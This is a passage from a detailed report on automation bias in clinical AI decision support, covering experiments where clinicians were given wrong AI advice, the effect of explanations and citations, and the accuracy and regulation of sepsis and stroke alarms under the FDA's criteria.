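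But people who relied more on advice under the countdown did not necessarily rely on it too much. The countdown also raised the average error of their unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, and someone whose own judgment has become less accurate should give more weight to advice.

A rough calculation shows how much more a person should rely on the AI under time pressure. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate weighted average of their answers gives the AI a weight of *p*² ÷ (*p*² + *a*²), where *p* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* is the typical size of the AI's. If 0.48 was the right weight without a countdown, and *p* rises as it did in the experiment while *a* stays the same, the right weight becomes 0.54. The exact match with the experiment is a coincidence, and the errors may not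 be independent, because people and programs may well find the same images difficult. Still, the whole increase in reliance could have been a sensible response to having less time.

The AI also helped overall. Participants under the countdown were off by an average of 12.2 points when they could see its estimates, compared with 13.6 points when they worked alone with no time limit. Part of that improvement may come from practice, because the round with the AI always came second.

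Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown, though the FDA's rule on urgency doesn't take experience into account. The researchers sorted participants into four bands by years of experience, and in their statistical model reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, which is three times the effect of the countdown, but only two participants had worked for less than five years.

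*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) separately analysed the same experiment for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own mistaken first estimate. The countdown weakened this pattern, so time pressure doesn't appear to make every bias worse.

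It is also unclear how closely a countdown resembles clinical urgency. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed for time because of the number of cases waiting, and that few have a clock running on each slide. An emergency physician treating a stroke faces a different kind of pressure, because the patient is getting worse and colleagues are waiting for instructions.

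### Advice before or after a first judgment

Experiments with people who were not experts at the task suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on when the advice arrives. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, summarise three of them. (Their own experiment with trauma clinicians kept everyone under a countdown, so it can't show what more time would have changed.)

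Rastogi and colleagues asked participants to predict how well students would do and showed them an AI prediction at the start. Participants who had more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. This result fits the FDA's account well.

Cao and colleagues showed the advice later, after participants had made an initial decision about a spatial puzzle or a counting task. More time made participants more likely to abandon their own answer and accept the AI's. Both results make sense if people who are short of time tend to stay with whichever answer came first, and Mastrianni and colleagues interpret them similarly.

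In the third experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had laypeople choose medications. Under time pressure, participants answered faster when they saw the advice before making their own first decision than when they saw it afterwards, and their accuracy was similar. Early advice can therefore save time without an obvious loss of accuracy, at least in tasks like this one.

For clinical software, this means that urgency could make people rely on a program more or less. A sepsis alarm may go off before the nurse has formed any opinion about the patient, and if the alarm is wrong, a hurried nurse may still rely on it too much. When a program comments on a prescription the physician has already written, a hurried physician may ignore a good warning, which is dangerous but is not automation bias.

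Experiments on other tasks have also had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues, in which people relied more on automation under time constraints, and another by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants matched faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system. They were most likely to follow its decisions when they had the least time, which was also when its help improved their performance most. Time pressure did not make them significantly more likely to accept the system's errors, but the system made few errors, so the experiment could have missed an effect. In every time condition, participants with the system's help did worse than the system would have done alone, so on the whole, following it more would have improved their performance.

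Some experiments show that time pressure harms performance, but not that trust in the machine is the reason. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people looking for targets in luggage were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the difference came from missed targets, which can happen simply because hurried people haven't finished looking. Accuracy was also slightly lower with an automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

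### Time to look things up

The study protocol *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* draws on earlier work to distinguish time constraints from time pressure. Any task with a deadline has a time constraint, but time pressure exists only if the deadline causes stress and people feel a need to cope with it. An experienced trauma team with two minutes to act has a time constraint but may feel fairly calm.

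*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* reports the results of that study. Participants first answered clinical questions without help or a time limit. They then answered them again with a system for searching the medical literature, under high, medium or low time pressure. In the second stage, they answered 41.0% of questions correctly under high pressure, 54.9% under medium pressure and 64.7% under low pressure. Compared with their earlier answers, the high-pressure group improved by about 10 percentage points and the low-pressure group by almost 29.

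The search system didn't recommend an answer, so automation bias in the FDA's sense can hardly explain the gap. More likely, participants with less time found or absorbed less of the evidence. The agency raises this difficulty under Criterion 4. Reading a short explanation on a screen is easier than searching the literature, so the loss might be smaller with well-designed software.

### How far the footnote goes

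Cummings's paper supports part of the FDA's 2022 sentence on single answers, since the aviation research gives good reason to think that people shown a computer's answer often stop looking for other information. But the FDA was comparing one answer with "a list of options or complete information". The flight experiments didn't make that comparison, and the pilots who did better were given no suggestion. The students in the gauge experiment had complete information from gauges they knew to be accurate, and they still followed the wrong prompt most of the time. That result is evidence against the FDA's hint that complete information protects people. It is also a problem for Criterion 4, which relies on clinicians using the information they have.

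Since January 2026, the FDA has cited the paper to support its claim about urgency. A paper about time-critical systems is better suited to that claim, but a 2004 review of aviation research is weak evidence for an unqualified claim about clinicians. The later experiments support a more limited claim, that people often use automated advice more when time is short. Rastogi and colleagues found that people also corrected the advice's mistakes less under time pressure, in a task for non-experts, but the pathologists and the face matchers did not accept significantly more wrong advice.

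The rule itself is now based on the lack of time for review, so the study of literature searching would have been a better source for it than anything in the footnote.

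## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

Researchers have tested automation bias in medicine by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. They have done this with prescriptions, mammograms and, most recently, diagnoses from chatbots. The bias occurs in all three, but estimates of its size depend on what the researchers count and what they compare it with.

In the fullest version of the experiment, clinicians judge some cases without advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. If they ignored the wrong advice, their accuracy would stay at the unaided level, so the drop below that level measures the bias. Some researchers compare separate groups, while others have each clinician answer every case twice, before and after seeing the advice. The second method also shows which decisions changed.

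### Counting the changed decisions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the before-and-after method to test 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The advice came from CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers did not plant errors in CORA's answers because enough of them were already wrong.

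The 736 decisions came out as follows:

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong at first** | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled only 23 right ones.

Those 23 harmful changes are 3% of all decisions, but that figure understates automation bias, because CORA could only mislead a physician who started with the correct answer and then got wrong advice. That happened 48 times, and in 17 of those cases (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. By subtraction, the other six harmful changes came when CORA's advice matched the physician's correct first answer, so the advice can't explain them.

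The 3% is an estimate of how often a harmful change would occur with this program and these users. The 35% is how often physicians made such a change when the program was wrong and they had been right, which is closer to what the FDA means by automation bias. The pathologists' 7% is the same kind of figure as the 3%.

### Prescribing

Goddard (2012), in her doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, tested 26 British general practitioners on 20 simulated cases each. The doctors chose a prescription, saw the software's advice and could then change their choice. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases.

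The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The doctors went from wrong to right in 13.1% of cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%. They changed their prescriptions about as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so they had trouble telling the two apart. Four doctors called the software unreliable afterwards, but all four had changed some prescriptions, and two had changed at least one from right to wrong.

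The doctors saw only a recommendation, with no rationale. When Goddard asked them what mattered in the design of such software, they most often mentioned a rationale. Few of the doctors she approached took part, so her sample was small and she had to drop a planned test of time pressure. About 27 harmful changes are also too few to show which doctors are most at risk.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted in an earlier review, *Automation bias*, that most research found better overall performance with decision support but often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. According to the thesis, the rate of changes from right to wrong in the studies they reviewed was 6% to 11%.

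Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error that the FDA describes. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list included one drug that the patient should not have. The system gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios, correctly warned about the dangerous drug in another third, and missed that drug but warned about a safe one in the rest.

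| Share of scenarios with the error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Taken alone, the 77.8% figure exaggerates the bias, because the students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs without any software. When the software failed to warn them, the share they missed rose by about 29 percentage points. False alarms raised the rate of another mistake, which students seldom made otherwise, by about 57 points.

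Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases significantly changed automation bias. These results raise doubts about Criterion 4 (independent review) as a safeguard, because people who could easily have reviewed the advice often followed it anyway.

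Practising doctors might do better than the students in the experiment, whose average age was 24 and most of whom rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Leaving out a safe drug often does less immediate harm than prescribing a dangerous one. Every dangerous drug in the experiment posed a significant risk, and one was potentially lethal.

### Mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

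*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results by readers' level of experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the most experienced they were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures are among the most dramatic in the field, but they overstate the bias as defined above. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, and the fall in accuracy partly reflects the loss of correct advice. An inexperienced reader given no suggestion might have scored well below 79.7%. The difference between the groups is more informative. Experience gave some protection, as it did for the pathologists, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the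 wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice on medical images and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. People may rely too heavily on advice from any source. If so, a mistaken consultant poses a similar risk, though software can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

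### Physicians with a flawed chatbot

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong, which could make their errors more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT in a protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, and reported the results in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other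 half, the researchers had inserted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

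Half of the advice the second group received was unaltered, so the damage in the three altered cases was presumably greater than the average. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so a sizeable minority never saw the errors or had less chance to be misled by them.

The physicians had twelve and a half minutes per case and no real patient waiting. Over-reliance therefore doesn't require an emergency, so the FDA's rule on time-critical decisions can cover only some of it. The training didn't prevent over-reliance, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

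The trial lacked an important comparison group, clinicians working without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice but not that it is worse than no advice. A chatbot with serious errors in half of its answers is also unusually bad.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI support. Correct support greatly improved their diagnoses, and incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they had been without it.

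### Whether it helps to show the basis

Criterion 4 rests on the hope that clinicians who can see the reason for a program's answer will notice when the reason is bad.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

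An ordinary AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. For half of the participants, the program also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced its prediction. Some of these explanations should have revealed the bias. For instance, they showed that a model was using low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

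With explanations, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was 2.3 points less than without them (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy but not a useful partial one, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the loss.

Highlighted images may be poor explanations. Someone who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray still has to work out how the program interpreted it. In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and reached 88.5% when they also saw a similar visual explanation. The second gain was not statistically significant, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review. These programs analyze medical images, so they would fail Criterion 1 however good their explanations were.

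*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. The study randomised 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference was wide, from 0.3 to 14.2.

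Spitzer and colleagues concluded that written reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their own figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time. With the brief output, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the little explanation it contained was correct. (A ranked list of diagnoses did worse than either.)

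Part of the improvement may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for correctness. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed cases where the advice could have mattered most. Perhaps the reasoning mainly persuaded radiologists to accept correct answers. That would be a benefit, but Criterion 4 is meant to help clinicians reject incorrect ones.

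Other results suggest the same, with less certainty. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a model. Revealing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. But the estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 7 to almost 7,000. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

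In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged a model that showed how it had used outside tools to reach its answer. The researchers inferred trust from how the physicians ranked the outputs. Physicians trusted incorrect output in 23.9% of cases. Overall, their trust matched the model's accuracy better than it did for a version without tools, but that comparison combines trusting wrong answers with distrusting right ones, so it doesn't establish that over-reliance fell.

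### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The CORA experiment comes closest to the review that Congress described. Chanda and colleagues showed physicians the sources behind each answer and made them judge whether each source supported the answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was right. In ordinary practice, many physicians would probably not have opened the citations.

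The review was informative. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations thought that at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, the results split sharply:

| Physician's view of CORA's citations | Kept the right answer | Switched to CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
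| None supported its answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 2 of 25 |
| At least one supported its answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 15 of 23 |

Physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers with poor support, but they gave up the correct answer about two times in three when the support for the wrong one looked good.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Questions with a plausible source for the wrong answer may have been harder, and a physician who already doubted the first answer may have judged the citations more favorably. Still, the finding shows a weakness in the idea of independent review, because the program that chose the answer also chose the evidence. A physician who reads only that evidence is not checking the answer very independently.

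It would be unfair to call all 15 switches careless. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) in which it disagreed with the physician, one of the two was right, and the physician thought a citation supported CORA. A physician who always switched in that situation would usually have been correct, so some of what looks like automation bias in the table is the result of a sensible policy that sometimes fails.

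None of these experiments tested the full disclosure that the FDA recommends, which goes well beyond citations or reasoning.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint by Sheikh, Alizai and other researchers, reports a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. Sheikh and Alizai had both worked on the earlier ChatGPT trial. The physicians were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

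The benchmark figure is roughly what the FDA means by disclosing test results. The traffic light combined ratings from three other language models to give the physician a second opinion on each case. The trial can't separate the effects of the two. The traffic light probably had most of the effect, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which of six answers is wrong. A physician might also have followed the traffic light as uncritically as others followed ChatGPT. That works well when the other models catch the error, as they may with errors that researchers plant, but models can also make the same mistake.

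### Harm from wrong advice and gain from right advice

A regulator needs to know whether clinicians make better decisions with the software overall, and measuring only the harm from wrong advice can't settle that. Suppose that accuracy rises by *g* percentage points when the software is right and falls by *h* points when it is wrong. The gains and losses cancel out when the software is right in a share *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*) of cases. Three of the experiments give enough information for a rough calculation:

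| Experiment | Gain when the software was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 16.1 points | 18.5 points | 53% |
| Lyell and colleagues, both prescribing errors | 42.9 fewer errors per 100 scenarios | 85.6 more errors per 100 scenarios | 67% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanation | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 80% |
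| Jabbour and colleagues, with explanation | 4.4 points | 9.1 points | 67% |

The ordinary model in the Jabbour experiment was sometimes wrong, so the last two figures are the shares of cases in which the model would have to behave normally. The difference between them is too uncertain to be evidence that explanations help.

CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, well above its break-even point. The physicians more often trusted it too little than too much. In 61 cases they kept a wrong answer when CORA had given the right one, and in 17 they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. With CORA's help they were right 82.6% of the time, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The version they used ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. On a larger set of dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues found that CORA scored 93.0% with GPT-5, a stronger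 model.

This does not mean that clinicians should stop checking the software's advice. The calculation treats every error as equally bad, so a program could pass it easily while causing a few deaths that an unaided physician would have prevented. It also does not account for changes in how people use the software. They may check a program less as it improves, and each remaining error would then do more damage.

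Planted errors also make the comparison harder. Researchers usually made the advice wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, partly because lower error rates would require many more participants. Real errors are likely to be rarer and to fall on harder cases, as CORA's did. Physicians working alone were right on 52% of the decisions where CORA was wrong and 73% of those where it was right. Wrong advice can do less damage to accuracy on hard cases, because clinicians would have answered more of them incorrectly anyway. Errors planted in easy cases put more correct answers at risk, but they may also be easier to spot.

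Recent reviews find that AI helps clinicians on average, with many exceptions. *AI Consilium* found that clinicians who use language models do better than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects vary widely and the studies carry a substantial risk of bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that AI tools improve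 decisions only some of the time, often for unclear reasons.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised trials of language models used written cases that didn't change as the physician worked. In a real consultation, the physician can ask another question, order a test or see the patient again the next day. The participants also knew that their mistakes couldn't harm a patient, which may have made them less careful. But they usually worked in a quiet setting, on one task at a time. The experiments on prescribing, mammograms and chatbots all stopped at the clinician's decision, so they don't show how often a pharmacist, a nurse or a later test result would have caught the mistake before it reached the patient.

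## Sepsis and stroke alarms

Most of the experiments with wrong advice used written cases. Sepsis alarms already run in hundreds of American hospitals, so researchers can compare the alarms with what happened to real patients. Example 12 in the FDA's 2022 guidance covers this kind of software, which analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a health care professional.

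### Why hours matter in sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The United States has about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites research in which mortality was 4% higher for each hour of delay in treatment.

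That is a reason to hurry, but perhaps not to skip checking the patient's record. Suppose that 10% of patients with sepsis die and that the 4% is a relative increase. An hour's delay would then raise mortality from 10% to 10.4%, or four more deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis. A five-minute delay would cause about one more death per 3,000. This calculation is crude, because the 4% comes from an association and some patients deteriorate much faster than average. Still, it suggests that a clinician can usually take a few minutes to check a sepsis alarm, but not several hours.

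### What the software uses and produces

The best studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems first released in 2018. The second version, released in 2022, combines the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital system trains it on its own past patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier use of health care.

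The program gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it can trigger an alert. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the threshold that would catch 60% of cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not at Emory.

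This makes independent review under Criterion 4 difficult even for a clinician with plenty of time, who would need to know what a score means in their own hospital and which of the patient's details raised it. Epic gives its customer hospitals full details of how it developed the model, but a nurse on the ward may never see them.

### Why the alarm is a device

In 2022 the FDA called the alarm a device under Criterion 3, because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. The agency also counted a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as a specific output, so more cautious wording would not have changed that conclusion.

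The FDA did not cite Criteria 1 or 2 (the type of data) against example 12, so the imagined program presumably passes them, though a real sepsis model might not. In example 25 of the same list, software analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen measurements, possibly taken from the patient's record, to warn of deterioration. The agency called these measurements a pattern, so the software fails Criterion 1.

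Epic's model uses vital signs and updates its score four times an hour. If it analyses how those vital signs change, it probably resembles example 25 more than example 12, and its data would make it a device regardless of automation bias. If it uses only the latest reading, Epic has a better argument that each reading is ordinary medical information. The automation-bias argument may therefore determine whether fewer real sepsis products are devices than example 12 suggests.

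### Two stroke programs

The FDA gave two other stroke examples in 2022. In example 27, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's score or report on a suspected stroke patient's head scan, and identifies whether the clinician should start a specific drug. In example 28, software combines the radiologist's findings with other information from admission and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre for an intervention.

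Both programs pass Criterion 1 because a radiologist, rather than the software, has already analysed the scan. Software that analysed the image to distinguish a stroke caused by a blockage from one caused by bleeding would fail Criterion 1 regardless of urgency.

The case for urgency is stronger in stroke than in sepsis, because brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked. Errors are also harder to undo. A drug that dissolves clots can cause serious bleeding, and wrongly sending a patient to a distant hospital delays treatment that the first hospital could have given.

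However, these programs may be easier to check than a sepsis model. If the scoring algorithm has only a few inputs, a stroke physician can repeat the calculation in less time than it takes to phone the other hospital. In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as enough to fail both simple scores and complex models, regardless of how long a particular program would take to review.

The distinction between one answer and a list makes little sense for a transfer decision. The patient either goes or stays, so a program could avoid giving a single answer by listing both options. The FDA's rule on urgency prevents this workaround, so it matters more in these cases than the rule on single answers.

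### The alerts that the FDA permits

The FDA also lists alerts that are not device functions, provided they meet Criterion 4. Software may warn of a dangerous drug combination or a drug allergy. It may also flag an out-of-range laboratory result when a clinician orders a medicine. The agency's example is a warning about low potassium or magnesium when someone prescribes digoxin, a heart drug.

Severity doesn't distinguish these alerts from a sepsis alarm, since an allergic reaction or a disturbed heart rhythm can also kill. Urgency doesn't distinguish them very well either, because a nurse may give a hospital patient a new drug within minutes of the order, leaving the prescriber little time to consider the warning.

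A better distinction is how much the clinician has to check. A potassium warning is based on one result, one drug and one reference range, which the laboratory or the clinician set in advance, so the prescriber can see its whole basis at a glance. A sepsis score may depend on dozens of items, too many to explain in one line on the screen.

The permitted alerts also respond to something the clinician has just done. The prescriber already has a plan, and the alert gives a reason to reconsider it. A sepsis alarm may reach a nurse who was not thinking about infection. The experiments on early and late advice suggest that people in a hurry may stick with whichever answer came first, so a sepsis alarm could have more influence than a permitted alert.

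Neither distinction fully matches the FDA's examples. A simple stroke score is a device, even though it is about as easy to check as a potassium warning. The permitted group also includes the prescribing alerts that misled medical students in a study by Lyell and colleagues.

### No time limit

At the FDA's October 2022 webinar, Brendan O'Leary declined to name a cut-off for time-critical decisions and told developers to aim for recommendations, not alarms. Later questions showed that this advice is hard to apply. One participant, Karen, described software that notifies an expert when a measurement is outside the normal range, and the expert then contacts the patient. O'Leary thought it might be "trending a little bit more towards alarm or alert", depending on the context.

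Another participant, David Bragg, said it sounded as though almost anything with an alert would be a device, even a message that a monitor was no longer sending data. O'Leary suggested asking whether the message was really a reminder, such as a note that a patient's record shows no annual flu shot. That question is easy to answer in extreme cases, but a potassium warning falls between a flu-shot reminder and an alarm about a collapsing patient.

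The agency has since moved away from the word "alarm". At the FDA's town hall on 11 March 2026, Aneesh Deoras pointed out that the statute does not explicitly carve out alarms or alerts from the device definition. An alert can be non-device CDS if it meets all four criteria, and the main consideration is whether the healthcare professional has time to review the basis for the recommendation. He added that software is not a device just because it is used in acute care or for intensive-care patients.

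Deoras also discussed a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. It fails Criterion 4 because it supports a time-critical decision, but he said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail. Covington noted in January that the 2026 text left the meaning of "time critical" uncertain.

Data from real sepsis alarms suggest why a cut-off would be difficult. Wong and colleagues measured how long before the onset of sepsis the model's score first crossed the threshold, in the cases it caught. The median was 1.9 hours at Emory and 7.3 hours at Michigan. At Emory, the interval was less than about 40 minutes for a quarter of those patients and more than six and a half hours for another quarter. A clinician using the same software may therefore have time to read the whole record or barely enough to reach the bedside, and can't tell which at the time.

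This is also a problem for Mark Sendak's suggestion that developers could lengthen the prediction window to give clinicians time to decide. The window sets only a maximum delay, so a prediction of sepsis within 12 hours is also correct if sepsis begins in ten minutes. To guarantee time for review, a developer would have to predict only cases that begin after a minimum delay, and the program would then give no warning about the most urgent patients.

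### How accurate the alarms are

The first version of Epic's model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in a well-known 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests of the first version.

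Those figures are out of date for hospitals that have switched to the second version. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues examined about 227,000 hospital and emergency department visits. On the same patients, the area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version.

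Other systems may have fewer false alarms. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, covers TREWS, a sepsis alarm that Adams and colleagues tested prospectively in 2022, in five hospitals with about 590,000 patients. About 27% of its alarms were correct, so there were nearly three false alarms for each true one. The review also covers a small early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds information from a language model. In that pilot, 32% to 36% of alarms were correct, and the system caught 68% to 72% of sepsis cases. Comparisons between systems are risky because the hospitals, patients and definitions of sepsis differ.

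Whether an alarm counts as true or false can depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Sepsis occurred in 5,832 of these visits by the definition most common in research, but in only 2,366 by one based on a federal quality measure for hospitals.

Over-reliance on a sepsis alarm could also inflate its measured accuracy. The research definition of sepsis requires organ damage and a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspected infection from a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a physician to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct.

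Wong and colleagues studied hospitals where the alarms were live, which could have affected their results. Any effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the new version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

They also tested whether the program's scores partly reflected what clinicians already suspected. When they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test common in suspected sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not cause a similar drop. Wong and colleagues found only small drops when they used scores from before the first of any of these orders. But if a physician's own orders help to raise the score, the alarm isn't a fully independent second opinion.

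### What happens to 1,000 patients

Percentages are easier to judge as numbers of patients, so this table applies the published results for the second Epic version to 1,000 visits at each health system. The counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
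| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |
| Mass General Brigham | 29 | 24 | 5 | 188 |

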